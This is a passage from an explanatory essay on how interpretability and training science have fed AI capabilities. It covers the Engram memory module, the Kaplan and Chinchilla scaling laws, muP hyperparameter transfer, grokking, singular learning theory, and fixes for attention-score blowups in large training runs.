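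where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $d$ is the length of the list $h_t$, and training sets the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The gate matters because a phrase can mean different things in different texts. Reading a row takes the same effort however long the table is, so a developer can enlarge the table without adding computation.

Cheng and colleagues tested the module by comparing two models of the same total size, one with the table and one without. Both used a mixture of experts, as most large models now do. This design replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model without the table had 26.7 billion parameters, of which each token used 3.8 billion. For the Engram version, they cut the number of experts available to tokens in each layer from 72 to 55 and used the freed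 5.7 billion parameters for the table. Both models used the same number of parameters per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens of text in the same order.

| Benchmark | Mixture of experts | With Engram | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected version) | 60.6 | 64.0 | +3.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
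| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |

The paper's abstract reports a 3.4-point gain on MMLU, but its results show 3.0, and the larger figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux. The gains are odd for a memory module, since the gain on obscure facts was tiny and the gain on reasoning was the largest of the five. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table freeing the early layers for harder work.

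They also varied the table's share of the parameters that a given token does not use, with the rest going to experts. They tested this in models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, keeping each model's total size and computation fixed. The loss was lowest when the table got about 20 to 25 percent. In the larger model, it fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. A model that gave the table about 60 percent did about as well as one with no table, and larger shares did worse.

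Interpretability was used again after the training runs, to explain the gain. The logit lens, published by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, passes the activations at an intermediate layer through the model's final output step to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The early layers' predictions were closer to the final ones in the Engram model than in the baseline. A second method, which compares the activations of two models, matched layer 5 of the Engram model most closely with about layer 12 of the baseline.

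Cheng and colleagues take this as confirmation that the table effectively deepens the network. The result is consistent with that, but a table that merely recorded which word usually follows a phrase would also bring early predictions closer to the final ones. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) gives some support for this alternative. It reports that a similar module in image generation supplied general statistics about images and did not look up particular content. A small constant gate worked as well as a learned one, and replacing the memory's content with examples from the wrong class did no more harm than using examples from the right class. But images have no equivalent of names, so these findings may reveal little about text.

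### Engram in released models

DeepSeek built Engram into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in the Engram tables, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running it. The tables therefore make up about 27 percent of the parameters that a given token doesn't use, close to the split that worked best in the small experiments. They sit in layers 2 and 15, as in the 27-billion-parameter test. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar gated table of short phrases in layer 2, although this doesn't prove that Alibaba copied Engram. DeepSeek's use of Engram is stronger evidence of adoption than anything in the H3 line. The tables take up 203 gigabytes, 40 percent of the released files, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have included them out of habit.

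Chen and colleagues, who study how to compress the tables, found that removing them from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lowered its PopQA score by 36.8 points, a drop of more than two thirds. The model still wrote well-formed answers, but the facts were wrong. Their measurements also suggest that the gate works as its designers intended. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate's value was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three fragments of "Pianoplayers". When the team compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model named Ellen Gilchrist as the author instead of Anthony Burgess.

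The 36.8 points show where this model stores its facts, not how much Engram adds. In the matched test, a model trained without the table scored almost the same on PopQA as the one with it, presumably because it had learned to store the same facts in its experts. Only a comparison of that kind shows what the table adds, and Cheng and colleagues ran theirs with one model on each side, both trained by the module's inventors.

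Independent replication would require an outside team to train both versions again. Much of the follow-up work has other aims. *Memory Grafting* (2026) builds on Engram to develop another pre-training method, and *NGM* (2026) describes a memory for short phrases that needs no training because it reuses a model's existing token vectors. Alibaba's use of a similar table is indirect support, since Alibaba is a rival and had its own reasons to check that such a table worked.

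Engram has therefore been adopted in a large released model. Chan said in 2023 that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had reached that level. He was asking about state-of-the-art models, and V4.1-Flash is not at the very top, but the design survived scaling from 27 billion parameters to nearly 750 billion.

The evidence that interpretability made the difference is weaker. Language researchers have used tables of short phrases for decades, and Cheng and colleagues list several recent teams that added such tables to transformers. One of those designs, OverEncoding, gained little from its table when other researchers combined it with a mixture of experts. The interpretability findings may have contributed the table's placement. Designs such as OverEncoding put the table at the input, whereas Engram puts it after one round of attention, when the gate has some context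 to use but the model has done little processing of the name. When Cheng and colleagues tried a single table at each of twelve layers, layer 2 gave the lowest loss and later layers did progressively worse, as the findings about names would predict. But an engineer who tried all twelve positions would have found layer 2 without those findings.

The influence may also have come through the people who worked on the paper. Damai Dai, one of its co-authors, was the first author of a 2022 study that identified "knowledge neurons", individual units in feed-forward layers that seem to hold particular facts. After years of studying how transformers store knowledge, Dai was well placed to ask whether they should store it elsewhere. Readers could not tell from the paper's citations how much this experience mattered.

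### Circuits that changed no architecture

These successes come from a small part of the research. Interpretability researchers have worked out how GPT-2, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, and how it picks a later year when a sentence says that a war began in 1732. Neither circuit is known to have led to a new architecture, and the same is true of much of the work on where models store facts. Cheng and colleagues describe how studying feed-forward layers as a kind of memory led to methods for changing a single fact in a trained model, such as a landmark's location, without changing the architecture. Work on arithmetic circuits is more relevant to fixing models' mistakes, and work on retrieval heads, which copy from far back in a long text, is more relevant to running models efficiently.

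One likely reason is that a transformer already has the circuits that researchers find in it. An engineer who learns how GPT-2 picks the right name is learning about something the existing design can already do. Induction heads were useful to Fu and colleagues because they were working on a different design, which failed a test based on that circuit. The finding about names was useful to DeepSeek because it pointed to a job that the transformer did wastefully. Neither team needed the detailed wiring. Fu and colleagues built their own mechanism for the task, and the description of Diana at each layer doesn't identify any attention heads. A complete map of a circuit may therefore be less useful to an architect than a rough account of what a network has to do and how many layers it uses to do it.

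## How much has the science of training advanced AI capabilities?

Research on how neural networks learn has advanced AI capabilities far more than circuit analysis has. Most of the gain comes from scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer, and the stated goal of both was to make better use of computing power. Studies that try to explain learning for its own sake, such as work on grokking, have so far had almost no visible effect on large models.

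### Scaling laws

A developer can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so she has to decide beforehand how to split her budget between a bigger model and more text. A scaling law lets her estimate the best split from many small training runs.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, meaning individual weights. They found that when only the number of parameters $N$ or only the number of training tokens $D$ holds a model back, the loss follows a power law:

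$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095},$$

where $N_c$ and $D_c$ are fitted constants. The exponents are small, so progress is expensive. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. But the curves showed no sign of bending at the upper end, which gave developers a reason to expect a larger model to be better before they had built it.

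The team concluded that model size $N$ should grow as $C^{0.73}$ and training data $D$ as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is the computing budget. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. Model size should grow faster, even though the exponent relating loss to data is larger than the one for model size, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

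Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led this work at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei guided it. The paper's abstract and introduction present the laws as a way to allocate compute and mention no safety aim. The three of them and another co-author, Tom Brown, founded Anthropic with others in 2021. Anthropic has since treated the laws as a reason for urgency about safety, reasoning that if more compute reliably makes models better, powerful AI may arrive soon and safety researchers need to work on the largest models. Forecasts based on the laws also give some warning of what is coming, though they predict a model's loss, not which abilities will appear.

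### Chinchilla and the fixed budget

Two years later DeepMind researchers reached a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the added loss from a model that is too small and from too little text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so $C \approx 6ND$, and for a fixed $C$, increasing $N$ means reducing $D$.

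DeepMind used $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Dividing by six gives $N \times D = 9.6 \times 10^{22}$. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted ($A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.3392$, $\beta = 0.2849$, $E = 1.693$), the formula gives these predictions for this amount of computation, rounded to three decimal places.

| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
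|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 0.053 | 0.212 | 1.959 |
| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.085 | 0.143 | 1.921 |
| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.165 | 0.082 | 1.940 |

For the same compute, cutting the model from 280 to 70 billion parameters adds 0.032 to the predicted loss because the model is smaller, but removes 0.069 because it trains on more data. Below about 40 billion parameters, further cuts raise the total loss. The loss changes little between 40 and 70 billion, so the choice between them hardly matters. A common shortcut is to use 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the training compute $C = 120N^2$ for a model with $N$ parameters. For this budget, that gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

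Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost exactly that model and named it Chinchilla. With about the same training compute as Gopher, it scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against Gopher's 60.0. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needed less compute to answer each request. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Chinchilla had a newer optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) and a slightly different mix of text. It also rests on one pair of large runs. Still, few results in machine learning have been tested so directly at full scale.

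### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each weight moves at every step, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used a schedule of the same length for every model, then read off losses partway through. Those losses were higher than they would have been with a shorter schedule, which made training on less text look like a poor choice.

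Later tests count against this explanation. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point instead to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. The table is negligible in a huge model, but in a model with around ten million other parameters it makes up about half of the total. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan's and left out the table, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and fitted the same runs both ways, getting 0.49 with every parameter counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the schedule moved the result only slightly, and in the opposite direction from what Hoffmann's account predicts.

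Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's law on two datasets. They traced its difference from Chinchilla's law to the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and the failure to tune the optimiser for each model size. After correcting these, they got Chinchilla's law. The explanations overlap, since the last layer is about as large as the embedding table and Kaplan's count of compute excluded both.

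Chinchilla's own formula also needed correction. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, the confidence intervals Hoffmann and colleagues reported for this fit are implausible. A refit moved the exponent for model size from 0.46 to 0.51, in line with DeepMind's estimates from other methods. With the corrected constants, the best model size for Gopher's compute budget is about 72 billion parameters instead of 40 billion.

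### How much the laws changed

Some of the best evidence that developers relied on Kaplan's law is that they repeated its mistake of training large models on too little data. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and their developers trained each on about 300 billion tokens. By Chinchilla's estimate, a model the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion. Pearce and Song describe a trend towards smaller models trained on more data after Chinchilla changed the advice. Some teams may have copied GPT-3's settings or run out of clean text, but the change after 2022 is hard to explain without Chinchilla. This comes closer to showing that a finding made a difference than any of the evidence about H3 or Engram.

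By 2026, developers often deliberately depart from the Chinchilla ratio of training text to model size. The ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how a company that expects billions of requests does better with a smaller model trained on far more text than the ratio recommends. Researchers also use scaling laws to compare model designs, fitting a curve to each to predict which will perform best at a larger size.

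Researchers still dispute the formulas, mainly over how well they extrapolate. According to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), a law fitted only to runs with one ratio of tokens to parameters poorly predicts results at other ratios. In such cases, Kaplan's formula explained half of the variation and Chinchilla's explained 78 percent. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that borrows from both. When fitted to an L-shaped subset of one collection of training runs, its error for the farthest predictions was 1.57, against 9.82 for Chinchilla's. When fitted to the whole collection, the errors were 2.32 and 2.46, so the new formula seems most useful to developers who can afford only a few test runs.

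### Hyperparameter transfer

Hyperparameters are the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. Testing every combination of three settings at five values each takes 125 training runs, which is too many for a large model. A developer could instead tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one, but this fails, often badly, when the networks are set up in the usual way. When Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, copied settings from a small translation model to one four times as wide, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose sharply instead of falling.

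The best learning rate for a network depends on its width, which is the length of its lists of numbers. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input $x$ by a list $U$ of $n$ numbers and then by a list $V$ to get the output $V^\top U x$. The usual starting values make the entries of $U$ about 1 and those of $V$ about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the output begins at a sensible size. One training step with learning rate 1 changes $V$ to $V + \theta U$ and $U$ to $U + \theta V$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. The new output contains the term $\theta U^\top U$, which is about $\theta n$ because $U^\top U$ is a sum of $n$ squares. For the same $\theta$, the step therefore moves the output about 16 times as far at width 4,096 as at width 256.

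Lowering the learning rate for the whole network enough to control the output would leave the embedding table almost untrained, because changes to the table don't grow with width. Yang and colleagues' maximal update parametrization, or μP, therefore uses a separate rule for each part of the network. For a model $m$ times as wide as the small one, trained with the Adam optimiser, the rules are as follows.

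| Part of the network | Variance of the starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | unchanged | unchanged |
| Matrices inside the layers | divided by $m$, as usual | divided by $m$ |
| Output matrix | divided by $m^2$, usually by $m$ | divided by $m$ |

The rule also divides attention scores by the dimension of the query vector, whereas ordinary transformers divide by the square root of that dimension. If the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.004, then at width 4,096, $m$ is 16, so the matrices inside the layers use a learning rate of 0.00025 and the embeddings keep 0.004. Each part of the model then changes its activations by about the same amount per training step at any width.

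In their largest test, Yang and colleagues chose settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by running a random search on a model with 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller, and using the best settings it found for the large model. The search used 7 percent of the compute needed to train the large model once. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed comparably to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 across the team's evaluations.

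The size of the improvement is less certain than the saving. The team found out afterwards that the rerun had used a different method of encoding token positions. Their own model also used more precise arithmetic, because it kept diverging at lower precision. On one language test with worked examples in the prompt, it scored 74.7 percent, below the original's 79.1.

### Who uses μP

Microsoft's announcement, *µTransfer*, presents the method as a way to speed up research on networks the size of GPT-3 and larger, and credits OpenAI researchers with helping to verify it. GPT-4's technical report lists the µTransfer paper in its references but doesn't cite it in the text. Grok's published code contains multipliers that look like μP's, which is not very surprising, since Greg Yang co-founded xAI. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of notes on Meta's models, describes the company's MetaP method as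 hyperparameter transfer. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, claims in *The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization* that training has seldom become unstable since it adopted μP, though this is a vendor's anecdote. Together, these cases make adoption in widely used models very likely, even if no single one proves it.

Other teams have extended the rule well beyond width. *Don't be lazy* (2025) reports that settings transfer between models of 2 and 128 layers, which Yang's team had thought impossible, and that its method used 11.8 and 34.4 percent less compute than μP in models of 1.9 billion parameters. At Apple, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, gave thirteen types of component their own settings. They tuned these on a model with 50 million parameters, where training with one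 shared group of settings took 2.3 times as long to reach the same performance. When they reused them in a run with about 600 times the compute, the speed-up shrank to 1.32 times, but large runs are where compute costs most. *GQA-μP* (2026), by Chickering, Wang and colleagues, including researchers at Cerebras, derives the rule for a more efficient form of attention.

The rule has limits. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), mixture-of-experts models from 256 to 2,048 numbers wide all had the same best learning rate under μP, but each run lasted only 1.3 billion tokens. Such short runs may make the method look more reliable than it is, because *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, a constant pull of the weights towards zero. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026),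 settings from a 12-layer image model transferred to wider networks of similar depth but not to a much deeper one.

Developers trained large models without μP for years, though at some expense. DeepMind trained Gopher with a peak learning rate of 0.00004 and Chinchilla, which is half as wide, with 0.0001, so its engineers already knew roughly which way to adjust the rate as width changed. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, which covers tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters, reports that every common way of setting up a network lets settings tuned on small models transfer to larger ones if each layer gets a suitable learning rate. That research responded to μP, so it isn't an independent discovery. Most likely, μP made large runs cheaper to prepare and somewhat better, but none of them depended on it.

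### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish had worked on a smaller result of the same kind before the scaling laws. Training software averages the suggested weight changes, called the gradient, over a batch of examples before it updates the weights. A small batch gives a noisy average, while a very large one wastes compute because fewer examples would have given an accurate average. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) shows how to find a batch size between these extremes by measuring the noise, instead of trying many sizes.

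If $G$ is the true gradient and $S$ the total variance between examples, a batch of size $B$ gives a gradient whose squared length is on average $|G|^2 + S/B$. The noise scale is $S/|G|^2$. Suppose batches of 1,000 examples give a squared length of 5 and batches of 8,000 give 1.5. Then $S = 4{,}000$ and $|G|^2 = 1$, so the noise scale is 4,000. A developer using batches of 500 could speed up training by enlarging them, and one using batches of 100,000 gets almost no benefit from most of the examples. The measurement takes almost no extra computation, because large training runs already spread each batch over many chips and the software only has to compare the gradient on each chip with the average over all of them.

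The number depends on the learning rate, so it means little until the learning rate is about right. Kaplan's team used it to estimate that batches of one to two million tokens suited their largest models near the end of training. *Masterful* (2022) describes a commercial training platform for image models that uses the number to choose batch sizes automatically. It isn't public how many developers of large language models still measure it.

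### Grokking and phase changes

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then learns to get new ones right after much more training. Researchers at OpenAI described it in small transformers learning clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out that one such network added by rotating around a circle, using trigonometry. The circuit for this had been growing while the network still failed on new examples, and performance jumped once training had removed the memorised answers.

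Another safety researcher cited this work as interpretability that might eventually improve capabilities. If it led to a better understanding of how networks generalise, other people could change the training process to make networks generalise sooner. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, because it concerned toy models and puzzles far from the frontier. If it did help capabilities, he expected the path to be indirect and diffuse. The other researcher agreed that the work was good on balance, and said he had only wanted to show a trade-off worth making.

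What has happened since mostly supports Nanda's view. Researchers have shortened the delay in small networks, for instance by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient, which is roughly the step the critic imagined. But they needed no knowledge of Nanda's circuit, and nothing public suggests that a developer has used this method on a large model.

Research far from the frontier can still improve frontier models, however. *Tensor Programs V* is the fifth paper in a series on the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, and Yang and colleagues describe it as the first with a major practical benefit. The theory in the first four must have seemed about as remote from practice as clock arithmetic. One difference is that developers make networks wider every year, whereas grokking causes no trouble in commercial models.

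Grokking and the formation of induction heads are both phase changes, abrupt shifts in what a network can do during training. Scaling laws can look smooth despite such shifts, because the total loss averages over thousands of abilities that appear at different times. If developers could predict the shifts, they might order their training data better or stop unpromising runs early.

### Singular learning theory

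Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives one account of why phase changes happen. Classical statistics treats a model with more parameters as more complex. In a neural network many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. Watanabe's theory replaces it with the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which is low when a large region of nearby weight settings works equally well. With $n$ training examples, the theory scores a region of weights by approximately

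$$F = nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss there, and an idealised learner prefers the region with the lowest $F$.

Suppose a crude solution has $L = 0.50$ and $\lambda = 10$, and a more accurate one has $L = 0.49$ and $\lambda = 40$. With 10,000 examples, the crude solution scores 5,092 and the accurate one 5,268, so the learner stays with the crude one. With 100,000 examples, the scores are 50,115 and 49,460, so the learner uses the accurate one. The learner's behaviour changes abruptly at about 31,000 examples, even though nothing in the data changes at that point.

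The theory describes an idealised learner, but real training changes weights step by step and may never reach the better region, so the match between theory and practice is partly a conjecture. Researchers have estimated $\lambda$ in small transformers and used it to mark stages in their training. Many of them hope to make models safer by catching unwanted structure as it forms. The theory has not yet given developers of large models anything like Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters.

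### Do scaling laws count as interpretability?

Scaling laws don't count as interpretability, since researchers can fit them without looking inside a network. The gradient noise scale comes from inside the training process, but it doesn't count either, because it describes how the weights should change, not how the network reaches an answer. Nanda's work on grokking clearly does count.

It is unclear whether hyperparameter transfer counts as interpretability. Yang and colleagues derived their rule, μP, from how activations grow with width. Engineers check their code by measuring activations at several widths over the first few training steps. If the changes are the same size at every width, the rule is working. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that one wrong constant for the embedding table, an error in an earlier version, was enough to fail this check. Engineers do look inside the network,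 but they measure only the size of activations, which doesn't show what the model has learned or how it produces its outputs. It therefore seems reasonable to place μP just outside interpretability.

Whether the science of training counts as interpretability matters a great deal for any ranking. If scaling laws and μP counted, they would be by far interpretability's largest contributions to AI capabilities, and a worried reader might conclude that circuit analysts should stop publishing. If they are excluded, the case against circuit analysis rests on results such as H3 and Engram. Another reason to exclude them is that Chinchilla and μP were both explicitly intended to produce better and cheaper models, so the gains were not spillover, whatever the field is called.

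This record only partly supports Casper's suggestion that the worry about interpretability is really a worry about basic research on machine learning. Basic research has produced much larger gains, but grokking and singular learning theory are basic research too. Chinchilla and μP each gave developers a number they needed before an expensive run, and developers could trust it because someone had tested the rule at scale. The other work explained aspects of training but did not settle any such choice. But if an estimate of $\lambda$ from a small run ever predicted how well a much larger model would generalise, developers would adopt it quickly, even if its inventors had only wanted to spot deception as it formed.

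## Have measurements inside a model fixed unstable training?

Researchers have used measurements inside a model to fix one common kind of training failure, in which attention scores grow until the attention heads stop learning. Google researchers diagnosed it in a very large image model in 2023, and in 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a similar measurement to train a language model with a trillion parameters. Such measurements have helped less with sudden jumps in the loss, at least in a large 2026 run whose developers published unusually full records.

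### What an unstable run looks like

In a healthy run, the loss falls slowly and fairly smoothly. In a loss spike, it jumps within a few steps and usually soon comes back down. If it stays high or keeps rising, the run has diverged, and the developer has to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the trouble started.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, gives the record of loss spikes for six open models. In the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, the loss once rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back about 2,000 steps, and the second attempt passed the same point without a spike. In another spike, the loss jumped to about 18. When the team restarted from step 199,500, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past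 that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a restart from step 200,000 worked.

These repeats use a lot of compute. The longest rewind discarded 4,217 steps of about 34 million tokens each, or roughly 140 billion tokens, nearly half as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Every chip in the cluster repeats the lost work, and engineers have to decide each time how far back to go. A developer could make such failures rarer by lowering the learning rate, but the model would then usually learn less from the same compute.

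### How attention scores grow out of control

For tokens $i$ and $j$, an attention head computes the score

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad q_i = x_i W_q, \quad k_j = x_j W_k,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens' activations, $W_q$ and $W_k$ are weight matrices, and $d$ is the length of the query. The score depends on the product of two matrices, so if training doubles both, the score quadruples. Softmax then exaggerates the differences between large scores.

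Suppose a head scores three tokens 2, 1 and 0. The table shows what happens when both matrices double, and then double again. The last column is $w(1-w)$, where $w$ is the first token's weight. It measures how much that weight changes when the token's score changes slightly.

| Scores | Attention weights | Response of the first weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.0003 | 0.018 |
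| 32, 16, 0 | almost exactly 1, 0, 0 | 0.0000001 |

Training adjusts the queries and keys through this response, so when the response is close to zero, the gradient that reaches them is too. The head then keeps copying from one token even if that is a mistake, because training can barely correct it.

Large scores can also make a head more sensitive to small changes. If two tokens score 1,000 and 998, they get weights of 88 and 12 percent, and raising the lower score by 0.4 percent swaps those weights. In a head with scores of 10 and 9.98, the same change moves each weight by only about one percentage point. Once a head's scores are in the thousands, an ordinary training update can therefore change its output drastically, which may be why growing scores sometimes end in a sudden jump in the loss.

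### Normalising queries and keys

Before 2023, the largest dense image transformer (one that uses all its parameters on every input) had about 4 billion parameters. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues trained larger ones for *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), but at around 8 billion parameters the loss diverged after a few thousand steps. They traced this to extremely large attention scores, which made the attention heads put almost all their weight on a single token.

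Their fix was to normalise every query and key before multiplying them. Normalisation divides a vector by its typical size, so a query of $d$ numbers always has length $\sqrt{d}$, however large $W_q$ becomes. The product of a query and a key is then at most $d$, and the score at most $\sqrt{d}$, or about 11 for a head with 128 numbers per query. Many versions then multiply the result by learned factors, called gains, which can raise the limit. Djolonga and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without normalisation, and training diverged only without it.

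The measurement then allowed them to train a model with 22 billion parameters. It was only slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter model at classifying standard ImageNet photographs (89.5 percent against 89.3), but the gap was wider on ObjectNet, a harder set of images (74.3 percent against 71.5).

It's less clear that this diagnosis was necessary. Zhai and colleagues described the same collapse of attention onto single tokens at about the same time, so others would probably have found a remedy soon.

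### Reproducing the failure in small models

Instabilities at large scale are hard to study because the same settings often work well in a small model, and few researchers can afford to make a large training run fail on purpose. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reproduced the same failure in small language models by raising the learning rate. Normalising queries and keys prevented it there too.

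To compare models they trained each one at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3 and computed

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{average over } \eta \text{ of } \big[\min(\ell(\eta), \ell_0) - \ell^*\big],$$

where $\ell(\eta)$ is the final loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell_0$ the loss before training, and $\ell^*$ the best loss at any of the rates. A model that fails at high rates gets a high value. Normalisation lowered the sensitivity considerably, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at 0.3. Sensitivity still grew with model size, though, so normalisation widens the safe range without removing the problem. The main rule for hyperparameter transfer, μP, did not make normalisation unnecessary at high learning rates.

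Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a failure. They recorded the largest attention score 2,000 steps into each run and noticed that every run in which it exceeded 10,000 had diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve of this score against model size. The curve for a rate of 0.01 suggested that the score would exceed 10,000 in the next larger model, which had 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model, and it diverged, with a largest score close to the predicted one.

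Large scores might have been only a symptom of the instability, so they also forced the scores to be large in a network with 10 million parameters. The loss began to worsen when the largest scores were around 1,000. At 10,000, the network predicted text worse than one with no attention or feed-forward layers.

Scores still grew out of control when the researchers replaced softmax with a function that treats each score separately, which counts against the explanation from starved gradients. Softmax's weak response may therefore be more a part of the damage than its cause. Wortsman and colleagues suspect the cause is that scores depend on the product of two growing matrices, because they found that queries and keys were getting longer, not better aligned with each other.

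The same habit of measuring turned up another problem. The Adam optimiser, in simplified form, changes each weight by

$$\Delta = \frac{v}{\sqrt{u} + \epsilon},$$

where $v$ is a running average of the gradient, $u$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, usually $10^{-8}$. With a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$, $\Delta$ is 0.99, about what it should be. At $10^{-8}$ it falls to 0.5, and at $10^{-9}$ to 0.09. Wortsman and colleagues saw gradients shrink towards this range as models got larger, so they lowered $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ in a model with 4.8 billion parameters, and its loss improved. Anyone who knew about the shrinking gradients could make this fix by editing one number.

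### Who normalises now

Normalising queries and keys has spread well beyond Google's image models. Google's Gemma 3 language models use it, and *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) follows their design. In *QUEST* (2026), the attention scores of an ordinary image transformer, far smaller than the 8-billion-parameter one, climbed rapidly before training crashed at about 20,000 iterations. *QUEST* normalises only the keys, which kept the scores stable and still lets each query partly control how sharply it attends.

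*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data. In longer runs and larger models, attention scores grew until the loss jumped. The usual normalisation helped, but its learned gains then grew in place of the weight matrices. The loss stayed almost flat while this happened, and the gradient increased only later. The team removed the gains, which they would have had little reason to do if they had watched only the loss.

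### Clipping in Kimi K2

Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which each token uses about 32 billion. Moonshot could not use normalisation because the model's form of attention saves memory during inference by never building the full keys. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the alternative.

Moonshot wanted to train with the Muon optimiser because, in its earlier experiments, models trained with Muon had learned substantially more from the same text than models trained with the usual Adam variant. But Muon made attention scores grow faster. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest score passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps, a level that Moonshot's researchers associate with loss spikes and occasional divergence.

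After each training step, the software applies a rule called QK-Clip to every attention head to correct the weights directly.

1. It takes the largest score $S_{\max}$ that the head computed during the step.
2. If $S_{\max}$ is above a threshold $\tau$, which was 100 for Kimi K2, it computes $\gamma = \tau / S_{\max}$.
3. It multiplies both $W_q$ and $W_k$ by $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

If a head reached a score of 400, $\gamma$ would be 0.25, and the software would halve both matrices, so the same inputs would then score 100. Kimi K2's scores also have a part that depends on position, and all the heads share one set of keys for it. For that part, the rule multiplies only the query matrix, by the full $\gamma$, so that correcting one head doesn't affect the others.

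The rule needs almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the scores. Only 12.7 percent of heads ever went over the threshold, all during the first 70,000 steps, so the rule had no effect after that. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens and reported no loss spike.

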